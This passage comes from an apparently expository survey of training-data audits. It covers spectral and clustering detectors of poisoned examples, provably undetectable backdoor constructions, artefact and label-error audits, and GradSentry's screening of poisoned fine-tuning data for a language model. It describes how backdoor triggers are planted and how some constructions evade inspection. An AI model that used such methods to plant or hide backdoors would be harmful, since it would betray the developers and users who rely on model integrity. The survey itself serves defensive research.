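The condition comes from the way in which poison adds to the variance. The overall mean lies a distance ε*D* from the clean mean and (1 − ε)*D* from the poisoned one. The average squared distance of the two group means from the overall mean, weighted by group size, is therefore

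(1 − ε) × ε²*D*² + ε × (1 − ε)²*D*² = ε(1 − ε)*D*².

The poison adds a variance of ε(1 − ε)*D*² along the line between the means. If neither group has a variance above 1 in any direction, the combined variance in any direction at right angles to that line is also at most 1. So the poison dominates the top direction roughly when this added variance is greater than 1. The table gives the distances in units of the standard deviation.

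| Poisoned fraction | *D* for the poison to dominate, roughly | *D* that satisfies the lemma |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 14 | 35 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 245 |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 | 2,450 |

When 5% of the examples are poisoned, a gap of 4.6 puts the average poisoned example about 4.4 from the overall mean. Its score is then about 19, while a typical clean example scores about 1. If the representation has 4,096 uncorrelated activations, each with a variance of 1, two randomly chosen clean examples are about 90 apart. A gap of 1,000, by contrast, would put the poisoned examples more than ten times as far from the clean ones as the clean ones are from each other.

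A much smaller gap would be enough if the auditor already knew which direction separates poisoned examples from clean ones. A gap of ten standard deviations along that direction would stand out at any poison rate, provided that clean examples are roughly normally distributed. But the direction is hard to find, because a very rare group adds almost nothing to the variance.

Manoj and Blum prove that, for a learner that fits its training data perfectly, the number of poisoned examples an attack needs does not depend on the number of clean ones. If an attacker plants *m* examples among *N*, the gap required for detection is about √(*N*/*m*). With *m* fixed, this gap grows with the dataset while the backdoor keeps working. Spectral audits may therefore work poorly on pretraining corpora, where the poisoned fraction may be tiny.

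*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recovers some of the lost sensitivity by first rescaling the representations so that the clean examples vary equally in every direction, a step known as whitening. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 1 along one axis and 0.04 along another, and 5% of the class is poison, shifted by 2 along the second axis. The poison raises the variance along the second axis by only 0.19, to 0.23, so the top direction is still the first axis and scores along it don't separate the poison from the clean examples. Whitening stretches the second axis fivefold, which increases the shift to 10 and the variance to 5.75, against 1 on the first axis. The auditor has to estimate the clean variance with robust statistics, which limit the influence of outliers, because whitening with the variance of the whole mixture would bring the second axis to 1 as well and hide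 the poison.

### Data without labels

The spectral signatures method examines data one label at a time, but pretraining text has no labels. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, explains that this matters because the method works best when the network has gathered the clean examples of a class into a fairly coherent cluster and the poisoned examples share a direction that the clean ones lack. A model trained to predict the next token may not represent its corpus this way.

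An auditor could treat the whole dataset as one class, as *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) does for collections of code, but the poisoned examples would then make up a smaller share of the class. In CIFAR-10, 250 poisoned pictures are almost 5% of their class but only 0.5% of the full training set, so the gap has to be three times as large. Clean examples also vary more across a whole dataset than within one class. Tran and colleagues tested a mild case by merging cats and dogs into a class of "pets", and their method still removed all or nearly all the poisoned pictures. But cats and dogs are much more alike than the contracts, poems and computer code in a pretraining corpus.

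Another option is to construct a class. *Where Do Backdoors Live?* (2025) did this for speech recognition, where the output is a transcript rather than a label, by combining 500 poisoned recordings with 10,000 clean ones. An auditor can't copy this exactly, because it requires knowing which recordings are poisoned. Labels don't guarantee success either. In one attack in the same study, the poisoned recordings formed no apparent cluster within their own class.

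### Backdoors and natural features

Even a perfect account of how the examples cluster might not reveal which cluster came from an attacker. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to a picture of something else then made the model more likely to predict "cat". But a dataset could plausibly contain cats wearing hats without any tampering. If an attacker and an honest photographer could have produced identical files, an audit based only on those files must give the same result in both cases, and will be wrong in one of them.

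An attacker can sometimes manipulate a model's answers without changing its training data. Adding a tennis ball to an ImageNet picture can make a model answer "tennis ball", and adding antlers makes CIFAR-10 models more likely to answer "deer".

Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that every detector depends on an assumption that an attacker can try to break. Spectral methods assume that poisoned and clean examples separate in the representation, but an attacker who knows this can design poisoned examples that don't separate from clean ones. Some detectors assume that the trigger is small or simple, but an attacker can use a hat, which is neither. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean ones, but poisoned examples with correct labels may help.

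The argument is sound, but it only considers the dataset in isolation. An auditor may also know who uploaded the pictures, or may want to know about the hats regardless of who added them. The argument also doesn't imply that detectors fail against the attacks people actually carry out.

Manoj and Blum show that a developer can detect a large enough poisoning attack if they know every trigger the attacker might use and none of these triggers changes an input's correct label. The developer trains a model to fit the training labels even when any of these triggers is added to the inputs. With enough poison this becomes impossible, because the model must label clean planes "plane" when the grey pixel is added, but label the doctored planes, which have the same pixel, "bird". A training loss that stays high therefore reveals that the data is poisoned, but not which examples are. Under similar assumptions,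 Manoj and Blum prove that filtering out enough poison and learning a backdoor-proof classifier are nearly equivalent problems, so a developer can't avoid the difficulty of filtering by switching to a more robust training method.

### The strongest-feature assumption

Khaddaj and colleagues propose assuming that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the dataset. They reason that if a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better backdoor, and there would be no reason to flag the weaker feature first.

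They define a feature's strength as how much the model's output on examples with the feature increases when it is retrained with one more such example. Let *g*(*k*) be the model's average output on examples with the feature, such as its margin in favour of their given label, when the training set contains exactly *k* other examples with it. The strength at *k* is then *g*(*k* + 1) − *g*(*k*). The formal assumption is that the backdoor, which occurs in *p* examples, is stronger by some margin at *k* = α*p* than every other feature that occurs in *p* examples, where α is the fraction of the data on which each model trains.

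The detector first trains 100,000 small image classifiers, usually on random halves of the data. It then fits a datamodel for each example, a set of weights that predicts a classifier's output on that example by adding up the weights of the examples it was trained on. The weights form a square table of how much each example supports each other one. Poisoned examples support one another because each helps a classifier learn the trigger, so they form a block of high values in the table. The detector searches for the group of *p* examples that receive the most support from inside the group relative to the support from outside.

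If the backdoor is stronger by a large enough margin and the datamodels are accurate enough, this group is provably the poisoned set. But finding the best group is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Khaddaj and colleagues instead start from 1,000 random groups and keep swapping examples in and out as long as the total improves. Because *p* is unknown, they repeat this for several group sizes. An example's final score depends on how often it ends up in the resulting groups. The proof does not cover this approximate search.

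The assumption can fail when an attack uses too much poison. In one experiment with a poison rate of 5%, even a random half of the data contained more than enough poison to teach the backdoor. Adding one more poisoned example had almost no effect, so the measured strength was close to zero, and ranking examples by it gave an AUC of only 0.61. When each model trained on 30% of the data instead, the AUC rose to 0.99. Leave-one-out retraining misses near-identical documents for the same reason. Khaddaj and colleagues justify their assumption by noting that *g* must climb steeply somewhere between no poison and all of it, but this doesn't establish where an auditor should measure. An attack could also be too weak, with a trigger that works only some of the time, in which case the detector might return a natural feature instead.

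### Comparing with a clean dataset

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues, 2025) bases its guarantee on a different assumption, that the auditor has a labelled dataset known to be clean. Its test uses conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of plausible labels that contains the true label with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is an error rate the auditor chooses. If two independent datasets are both clean, the sets they give for an input both contain the true label with probability at least (1 − ε)². At ε = 5% this is about 90%, so the two sets should have no label in common at most about 10% of the time.

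For a picture of a plane with the grey pixel, the clean dataset leads to a set without "bird", while the poisoned dataset leads to a set with only "bird". The sets don't overlap, so the auditor flags the picture. According to the theorem, every effective attack on labelled data with a trigger is detectable in this way. This follows largely from the definition, because Esfandiari and colleagues count an attack as effective only if it produces this kind of disagreement.

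This result doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, since the clean dataset supplies the missing information about what is natural. The result could help a developer who has a trusted set of labelled examples for a narrow task. Pretraining corpora lack such labels, and a trusted corpus of similar breadth would be very hard to obtain.

### Backdoors in cleanly trained models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 ordinary models from the internet for triggers like those that attackers plant. They found 315, with at least one in every model. A patch covering 0.9% of the picture made one ImageNet model give the same wrong answer for 94% of test pictures. Inserting the single word "tomatoes" changed the verdict of a model that judges whether film reviews are favourable on 90% of test reviews. Existing scanners,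 built for planted backdoors, found at most 65 of the 315.

A working trigger is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. Tao and colleagues attribute these natural backdoors mainly to the composition of the training data, and partly to the models' architecture and training procedure. They found the triggers by optimizing a change to the input until the model failed, not by looking for groups of training examples. An auditor could remove pictures of cats in hats, but an optimized patch may not appear in any training picture. An audit that traced the patch back to the data might find an imbalance spread across many examples, with no obvious ones to delete.

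### Undetectable backdoors

There are also backdoors that provably nobody can detect with a feasible amount of computing. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier performs well, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering the application slightly.

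The first construction works for any classifier. The company adds a component that checks the input for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of the key can produce. If the signature is valid, the component overrides the classifier's normal answer. Without the key, no efficient procedure can find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The bank might still notice the extra component by inspecting the network.

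The second construction withstands full inspection, but applies only to certain networks with one hidden layer. In the main version, the hidden layer computes cosines with random frequencies, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the cosines. The company draws the frequencies from a distribution with a hidden pattern, so that adding the key to an input flips the sign of every cosine and therefore the classification. Distinguishing these frequencies from ordinary random ones would require solving lattice problems that cryptographers believe are intractable. Spectral methods therefore fail too, even with access to all the weights and the training data.

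*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) extends the idea to deep networks. The result requires that the first layer be a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, that the later layers neither stretch nor shrink distances too much, and that the inputs be whole numbers in a limited range. The honest and backdoored models are then so close statistically that even someone with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. This is also a different kind of backdoor, which lets its owner make two very different inputs produce almost the same output.

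In all of these constructions the adversary controls the training, and in those that withstand full inspection it tampers only with the random numbers. The training data contain no poisoned examples, so the theorems don't directly limit what an audit of the data can find. Goldwasser and colleagues even suggest that backdoors planted through data would probably be detectable, given the success of spectral defences, though the example of the cats in hats is a reason to doubt this. The theorems do mean that if somebody else trained a bank's model, the bank can't conclude that the model is clean because the dataset is.

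## Audits of existing datasets: image artefacts and wrong labels

Most faults in training data, such as watermarks, near-duplicate pictures and wrong labels, are accidents rather than the work of an attacker. Some of the earliest audits of this kind, from 2019 and 2020, looked for artefacts in image datasets. Researchers call a model that reaches the right answer by relying on an artefact a Clever Hans predictor, after a Berlin horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its examiner's body language.

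### Layer-wise relevance propagation

To find out what a classifier relied on, these audits use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a way of computing relevance maps. LRP starts from the score that the network gives to one answer, such as "horse", and works back through the layers. At each neuron, it divides the neuron's relevance among its inputs in proportion to how much each input contributed to its activation. If *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j* in the next layer, the relevance of neuron *i* is

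*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ.

Suppose a network gives "horse" a score of 10, to which hidden neuron A contributes 8 and hidden neuron B contributes 2. Neuron A gets 3 units of its activation from a tag in the corner of the picture and 1 unit from the horse's head, so its relevance of 8 splits into 6 for the tag and 2 for the head. Neuron B gets equal amounts from the head and the grass, so its relevance of 2 splits into 1 for each. The map assigns 6 points to the tag, 3 to the head and 1 to the grass, which add up to the original 10.

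### Clustering the maps

Nobody has time to look at a map for every picture in a large dataset. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar maps so that a person only has to look at a few from each group. It has five steps:

1. Compute a relevance map for every picture with a given label.
2. Shrink the maps to a common size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance within each cell.
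3. Build a graph that links each map to the maps most similar to it.
4. Compute the eigenvalues of the graph's Laplacian, a matrix that describes the links, and look for a gap that reveals the number of clusters.
5. Assign each map to a cluster, and look at the pictures in each cluster to work out what the model relied on.

The Laplacian is *L* = *D* − *W*, where *W* contains the strength of the link between each pair of maps and the diagonal matrix *D* contains the total strength of each map's links. If we give every map a number *v*ᵢ, then *v* · *Lv* is the sum of *w*ᵢⱼ(*v*ᵢ − *v*ⱼ)² over all the links. When the graph consists of separate groups, this sum is zero if all the maps within each group have the same number, even if the number differs between groups. *L* therefore has one eigenvalue of zero for each group.

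Four maps that form two linked pairs, with links of strength 1, give eigenvalues of 0, 0, 2 and 2. The two zeros indicate two clusters. Real clusters are rarely fully separate. Adding a weak link of strength 0.1 between the pairs changes the eigenvalues to about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. The large gap after the second eigenvalue still indicates two clusters.

### Horses and aeroplanes in Pascal VOC

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied SpRAy to two classifiers on Pascal VOC, the image collection with the source tags on its horse pictures. One was a neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that summarizes local patterns in a picture. They had similar average precision for recognizing horses, 82% for the network and 80% for the Fisher vector classifier, but their relevance maps were very different.

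The maps of the Fisher vector classifier fell into four groups. In one, the classifier relied on the horse and rider, and in another on hurdles and other features of riding events. The other two groups came from pictures with a source tag, one from upright pictures and one from wide ones. When the researchers removed the tag from a picture, the classifier no longer recognized the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. The network's maps formed only one main cluster, and so did the pictures when the researchers clustered them without a model. An audit that used only the pictures or only the network would probably have missed the tags.

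The researchers already knew about the tags from inspecting individual maps, so the horse pictures were a test with a known answer. SpRAy also found a fault they had missed when they looked through maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network partly recognized aeroplanes by the borders of their pictures, where the software had added padding to make the pictures square. For aeroplanes this padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky, and changing it strongly affected the network's output. The fault came from how the pictures were prepared, so deleting examples would not have been the obvious remedy.

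### Extension to ImageNet

Pascal VOC has only 20 classes, few enough for a person to examine the eigenvalues of each. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, extended SpRAy to the 1,000 classes of ImageNet by ranking the classes automatically with a score. The score is high when the clusters in a class are far apart compared with the spread within each cluster. They looked for artefacts by hand in the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest, and 63 chosen at random. A very high score was a good indicator of an artefact, but a low score didn't rule one out.

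The artefacts included watermarks on pictures of garbage trucks and cartons, shop mannequins wearing stoles, a grey border around mountain bikes, and many nearly identical laptops. Some clusters were harmless, such as the two most distinct ones for swimming trunks, which contained good examples. Only the third showed an artefact, the bare upper bodies of men. Anders and colleagues used their own judgement to decide what counted as an artefact.

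They also tested whether the spectral-signature method, which finds backdoors by looking for the direction of greatest variation within a class, could find ordinary artefacts. In one version of CIFAR-10, they put a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane pictures and left the labels correct. In another, they put the patch on 10% of all the pictures and relabelled them "airplane". Spectral signatures detected the relabelled pictures perfectly (AUC 1.0) but did hardly better than chance on the correctly labelled pictures with the patch. In a correctly labelled picture, the patch is one of many features that predict the label, so training does less to strengthen the network's response to it.

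SpRAy missed some artefacts. In a test with handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues trained ten networks, colouring 20% of the pictures of a different digit for each one. SpRAy clearly separated the coloured pictures for six digits. For some of the others, the network had barely learned to use the colour, so there was little to detect. But the network trained with coloured eights often mistook other coloured digits for eights, and SpRAy did not detect its reliance on colour.

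After finding an artefact, Anders and colleagues tried to stop the model from using it. In one method, they added the artefact to pictures of other classes and continued training, so that it no longer predicted a single class. They measured the effect by adding the artefact to every picture in a test set of 100 classes. A jigsaw puzzle's cutting pattern made an uncorrected model's accuracy collapse, and the correction brought it back to about 50%. Correction also clearly helped with Chinese characters printed across cartons. It made little difference for the garbage-truck watermark, which had barely affected accuracy before the correction. A distinct cluster with an obvious artefact is therefore not enough to show that the artefact has much effect on the model.

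A second method leaves the model's weights unchanged, so it needs no retraining. It finds the direction in the model's activations that separates pictures with the artefact from pictures without it, and sets every picture's position along that direction to a typical value for clean pictures. This also removes any useful information that lies along the same direction. In the "stole" class, for example, every picture with rounded corners showed the same person in the same blue stole. Trying to suppress the corners in a later layer mainly made the model stop relying on the stole.

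### A reproducibility study

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations*, tested SpRAy under harder conditions than the early studies, where it had seemed close to automatic. Most of their datasets had only 1,000 pictures in two classes, and a misleading feature almost always went with one class. In the symmetric versions, 98% of the pictures in one class had the feature, compared with 2% in the other. The trained models relied heavily on the feature. SpRAy had to find the few pictures that broke the pattern, 10 in each class of 500, because correction methods need them to separate the feature from the right answer.

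The table gives combined results for the rare pictures in both classes, calculated from the group sizes and accuracies that Delzer and Bender report.

| Dataset | Misleading feature | Rare pictures | Pictures SpRAy put in the rare groups | Correct among these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | Brightness of the background | 20 | 21 | 19 |
| Smiling faces, symmetric | Opacity of a watermark | 20 | 42 | 13 |
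| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 239 | 237 | 162 |
| Blond hair | Gender | 20 or 10 | No usable result | – |

SpRAy did very well on the squares, which are artificial pictures with a simple misleading feature. For the smiling faces, fewer than a third of the pictures it singled out were right. The misleading feature there was a watermark, the same kind of artefact as in the early successes, but every picture had one and only its opacity varied. The follicles are the most natural test, because Delzer and Bender used that dataset without changing its balance. SpRAy found about two thirds of the rare pictures there, with about the same precision.

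Even these results took a lot of manual work. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable groups, so the researchers plotted the maps in two dimensions and drew the boundaries by hand. They also had to try different layers and settings. They knew which feature they were looking for, and doubt that somebody who didn't would get the same results. Clear-looking relevance maps didn't reliably indicate good clusters either, since on the squares, poor maps often gave good clusters.

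In some failures, SpRAy had found a different feature from the intended one. It grouped some tissue images by a black bar instead of the colours typical of each hospital, and it grouped portraits by background colour instead of gender. Delzer and Bender count these as distractions because they needed labels for one particular feature. In an untargeted audit, a black bar that occurs in only one class is a real discovery, but a conspicuous, minor artefact can hide a more important one.

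An alternative is to edit each picture until the model changes its answer, and then ask an expert whether the right answer has changed too. If the model changes its answer from "smiling" to "not smiling" because a watermark fades, it is relying on the watermark. The study's version of this approach adds such pictures, with their original labels, to the training data. It was the best of the five correction methods on six of nine datasets, even when the methods that need to know which pictures have the feature were told correctly which ones do. The study used an unbiased model in place of the expert, so it did not measure how much work the approach would take a person.

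### Artefacts in the embeddings

Many audits look for clusters or outliers among embeddings instead of using relevance maps. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) show in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* that pictures often end up close together for bad reasons, contrary to what these audits assume. They used BiLRP, an extension of LRP that explains why two pictures have similar embeddings by dividing the similarity among pairs of features, one from each picture.

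In one case, they combined 2,597 chest X-rays from a US hospital archive with 535 from an online COVID-19 collection, and trained a classifier on embeddings from PubMedCLIP, a medical image model. The classifier's accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 88.6%. But among the scans from the online collection, it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. BiLRP showed that the embeddings of two COVID-19 scans were similar largely because both had text printed on them. *All I Hear is Noise* describes a related finding, that covering the lungs in X-rays did not affect the performance of certain COVID-19 classifiers.

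General image models had similar problems. CLIP, which learns by matching pictures with text, treated two pictures of garbage trucks as similar because of a logo in the corner. Adding the logo to every picture of a truck lowered the accuracy of a classifier built on CLIP from 85.0% to 80.5%. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn by matching different crops of the same picture, based the similarity on the garbage trucks themselves. But in pictures of people holding fish, all three models responded to the people and not to the fish.

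Kauffmann and colleagues attribute these effects mainly to the way the models learn. Text in a picture helps CLIP match it with a caption, and a person in the middle of a picture is likely to appear in several crops. A map of embeddings that looks clean is therefore weak evidence that the dataset is clean. The encoder may have placed pictures close together because they share a logo, or it may have discarded the features that would reveal a problem. If it discards the features of fish, for example, a picture of the wrong fish can be embedded among pictures of the right one.

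Searching for outliers has the same weakness. Kauffmann and colleagues also examined a detector of manufacturing defects that scores each photograph by its distance from the most similar photographs of good products. Part of the score came from fine detail in the background. When they resized the photographs with better software, which smoothed this detail, the share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%.

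### Three ways to find wrong labels

Wrong labels are simpler to look for than artefacts because each one is a fault in a single example. Methods for finding them test how well the rest of the data supports each label.

Self-influence is the influence of a training example on its own loss. The example's own gradient serves as the query gradient, so the influence formula becomes

(1/*N*) *g* · *H*⁻¹*g*.

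A high self-influence means that the model gets an example right, or nearly right, mainly because it trained on that example. In the earlier illustration, where the model is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the self-influences are 2.25, 1, 0.25 and 9, so the 10 stands out.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) applied this score to MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, without adding any errors. Two of the pictures it singled out were labelled "3" but look more like badly written eights. In tests with planted errors, the choice of attribution method seems to matter little. *Integrated Influence* (2025) changed 10% of the labels at random in samples of 1,000 pictures from MNIST and CIFAR-10, and all the attribution methods it compared had similar AUCs. Random errors are a fairly easy test, though, because similar pictures rarely share the same wrong label, as they would if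 annotators had labelled every husky "wolf".

An auditor can look for wrong labels without computing gradients by comparing an example's label with those of its nearest neighbours, the examples with the most similar embeddings. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) flags an example if most of its ten nearest neighbours have a different label. This is easy to compute, but any problem with the embeddings also affects the results. The method may flag a correctly labelled photograph of a wolf if it has the same logo as many photographs of dogs.

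Confident learning, introduced in *Confident Learning* (Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, 2019), uses a classifier's predicted probabilities to find labels that may be wrong. A model may memorize the wrong labels it trains on, so the auditor splits the data into parts, often four, and gets the predictions for each part from a model trained on the others. The threshold for each class is the average probability that the models give that class across the examples labelled with it. An example counts as a confident disagreement if its probability for a class other than its label reaches that class's threshold. If an example reaches the threshold for more than one class, it counts towards the most probable of them.

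The table shows how this works for eight pictures.

| Picture | Label | Probability of dog | Probability of wolf | Counts as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Dog | 0.90 | 0.10 | Dog |
| B | Dog | 0.80 | 0.20 | Dog |
| C | Dog | 0.70 | 0.30 | Dog |
| D | Dog | 0.20 | 0.80 | **Wolf** |
| E | Wolf | 0.10 | 0.90 | Wolf |
| F | Wolf | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
| G | Wolf | 0.55 | 0.45 | Neither |
| H | Wolf | 0.15 | 0.85 | Wolf |

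The threshold for "dog" is the average of 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.20, which is 0.65. The threshold for "wolf" is 0.70. Picture D has the label "dog", but its probability of being a wolf is 0.80, so it is a confident disagreement. The model also gives picture G a higher probability of being a dog than a wolf, but that probability is 0.55, which is below the threshold for dogs, so G doesn't count.

To estimate the error rate, the auditor scales the counts to match the number of examples with each label. Of the four pictures labelled "dog", three are counted as dogs and one as a wolf. Only two of the four pictures labelled "wolf" are counted, both as wolves, so scaling treats all four as wolves. The estimate is one wrong label in eight, or 12.5%. *Confident Learning* proves that such estimates are exact, apart from rounding, under certain assumptions about the model's probabilities and the errors.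 One assumption is that the chance of a wrong label depends only on the true class. This often fails, because annotators are more likely to mislabel a blurred or ambiguous picture than a clear one.

### Error rates in practice

Testing a method on real errors requires someone to check every label, including those that no method flagged. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) did this for the 40,000 test pages of RVL-CDIP, a widely used collection of scanned documents sorted into categories such as letters and invoices. The review found 4,317 wrong labels and 402 uncertain ones, 11.8% of the pages in total. Confident learning estimated an error rate of between 2.0% and 6.0%, depending on the classifier.

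With its default settings, confident learning found less than a quarter of the wrong or uncertain labels. Flagging every page where the classifier's prediction differed from the label found more, between 24% and 38%. Another option was to rank the pages by how doubtful their labels were and inspect as many pages as there were wrong or uncertain labels. Between 35% and 40% of the inspected pages had such a label, about three times as many as in a random selection, but more than half of all such labels were further down the list.

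The review assigned a corrected category to only 1,166 of the 4,719 pages. This may partly explain the poor results, since confident learning flags a page only if the classifier confidently predicts a different category. A page that fits none of the categories, or several of them, may never get such a prediction. Consistent errors are another likely cause. If annotators always put a certain kind of form under "letter", the classifier learns the same mistake from the other pages and predicts "letter" too.

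*Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* compared several methods on 5,000 training examples in each of 11 settings with noisy labels. Its own method, the label-swap audit, works from the finished model and took 14 seconds. Confident learning took about 23 minutes on a GPU, mostly because it had to train four more models. The label-swap audit separated wrong labels from right ones better than confident learning in every run with asymmetric noise, where a class tends to be mislabelled as a particular other class, such as wolves as dogs. Some methods that use more computation or saved checkpoints came close to the label-swap audit or beat it in some settings. Scores that need only a forward pass, such as the loss and the neighbour vote, were less accurate once the model had fitted its training data. By then the model may have learned the wrong labels too, so the mislabelled examples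 have low loss and their embeddings have moved towards the wrong class.

### Rare but correct examples

An unusual example with the right label can look just like a mislabelled one. Suppose a dataset contains one picture of a hairless dog. No other picture helps the model recognize it, so its self-influence is high. Its nearest neighbours may be cats, and a model trained without it may confidently predict "cat". In the example with four numbers, the 10 has by far the highest self-influence whether it is a typing error or a genuine measurement. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes high self-influence as typical of both outliers and wrong labels.

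Deleting everything an audit flags can remove the only examples from which a model could learn about unusual cases. In RVL-CDIP, between 38% and 53% of the pages where the classifier disagreed with the label had a bad label. Deleting all these pages would remove 0.9 to 1.6 pages with good labels for every page with a bad one.

The usual solution is to have people check the flagged examples. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used confident learning to choose candidates for human review. The thresholds in confident learning also give some protection against flagging correct labels. Picture G, for example, might be a wolf with an unusual coat. A rule that flagged every disagreement would include it, but confident learning doesn't, because the picture's predicted probability of being a dog is too low.

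Another method, area under the margin, tracks how the model learns each example. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) names it and confident learning as two prominent approaches to finding wrong labels. The margin is the model's score for the given label minus its highest score for any other label, averaged over the course of training. Similar examples with the same label help the model learn a difficult example, which raises its margin. When an example's label is wrong, similar examples pull the model towards a different label, so the margin stays low until the model memorizes the example. The method can therefore help separate difficult examples from mislabelled ones if the dataset contains similar examples. The only hairless dog in a dataset may also have a low margin, so a person still has to check the image.

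## Experiments with planted backdoors

Researchers who plant a backdoor know which examples are bad, so they can count what an audit missed without a page-by-page review like that of RVL-CDIP. They can also train a model on the data left after the audit and measure the attack success rate, which is the share of inputs containing the trigger for which the model does what the attacker wants.

### Image classifiers

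Tran and colleagues planted 18 backdoors in CIFAR-10, each at two doses, 250 or 500 doctored pictures, equal to 5% or 10% of the pictures in the target class. The attacks succeeded between 74% and 99.9% of the time. The researchers then removed the pictures with the highest spectral scores and retrained the network. At the higher dose, at most 7 of the 500 doctored pictures remained. At the lower dose, at most one remained in 13 of the 18 cases, but 57 remained in the worst case. Even so, after retraining, each trigger worked at most 1.5 percentage points more often than it did on a network trained on clean data.

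The five attacks that left the most poisoned images in the training set at the lower poisoning rate had all succeeded less than 90% of the time. This fits the theory, since a trigger the network has learned only weakly should leave a weaker trace in its activations.

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced a related method that splits each class into two groups based on compressed activations from the last hidden layer. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), the activations of poisoned and clean images separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel in CIFAR-10.

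Both methods did much worse when Khaddaj and colleagues tested them on eight attacks on CIFAR-10. They measured how often the retrained network classified pictures correctly despite the trigger. An accuracy of about 86%, the same as on ordinary pictures, would mean the backdoor was gone. In the four attacks with wrong labels, activation clustering barely changed accuracy, which stayed between 11% and 49%. Spectral signatures raised accuracy from 50% to 78% in one of these attacks but left it at 31% or lower in the other three. Both methods did better when the doctored pictures had correct labels. Khaddaj and colleagues' own detector, which looks for the strongest feature in the data, brought accuracy to 83–85% in all eight attacks.

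The amount of poisoned data may explain part of the disagreement with Tran and colleagues. Khaddaj and colleagues define the attacker's budget as a share of the whole training set, so a rate of 5% would mean 2,500 poisoned images, or about a third of the target class once added. Detectors designed to find a small minority of poisoned images may work less well at that level. In the attacks with wrong labels, spectral signatures did worse at 5% than at 1.5%.

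### Gradients of fine-tuning examples

Because fine-tuning text rarely comes with class labels, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, score every example separately. Their auditor has the dataset and the model, but knows neither the trigger nor the planted behaviour. The audit takes place before fine-tuning, in six steps:

1. Run an example through the model and compute the gradient for the output layer, the matrix of weights that turns the last activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary. This gradient is also a matrix.
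2. Keep the first eighth of its rows and columns, to save computation.
3. Compute the 16 largest singular values of what remains, σ₁ to σ₁₆. Each measures the strength of the gradient along one of its main directions.
4. Divide each singular value by the sum of all 16, which gives shares *p*₁ to *p*₁₆ that add up to 1.
5. Calculate the entropy of the shares, −Σ *p*ⱼ log *p*ⱼ, and divide it by log 16. The result is close to 0 if one direction dominates, and 1 if all 16 are equally strong.
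6. Draw a smooth curve of the entropies across the dataset. If it has two peaks, set the threshold at the lowest point between them, and otherwise at 0.7. Remove every example above the threshold.

Suppose there were only four singular values. Values of 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 give shares of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05, and an entropy of 0.51 after dividing by log 4. Values of 4, 3, 2 and 1 give an entropy of 0.92, so a threshold of 0.7 would remove only the training example with this second set of values. Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because a clean example mostly reinforces what the model already does. A poisoned example must also connect the trigger to a new output, which spreads the gradient over more directions.

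The experiments with GradSentry used Llama-2-7B and four question-and-answer datasets of 3,401 to 5,000 examples each, with 10% of the examples poisoned. The triggers were rare tokens such as "cf", a fixed sentence about a film, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a biblical style of writing. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded between 50% and 99.5% of the time. GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate after fine-tuning was zero.

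GradSentry raised few false alarms on three of the datasets. On the fourth, WebQA, the entropies of clean and poisoned examples overlap more, and the reported scores imply that it removed between 250 and 300 of about 3,060 clean examples. When Zhao and colleagues varied the poison rate from 1% to 90%, GradSentry still found all the poison. With no poison in the data, it kept 97% of the examples on average, and 89% on WebQA.

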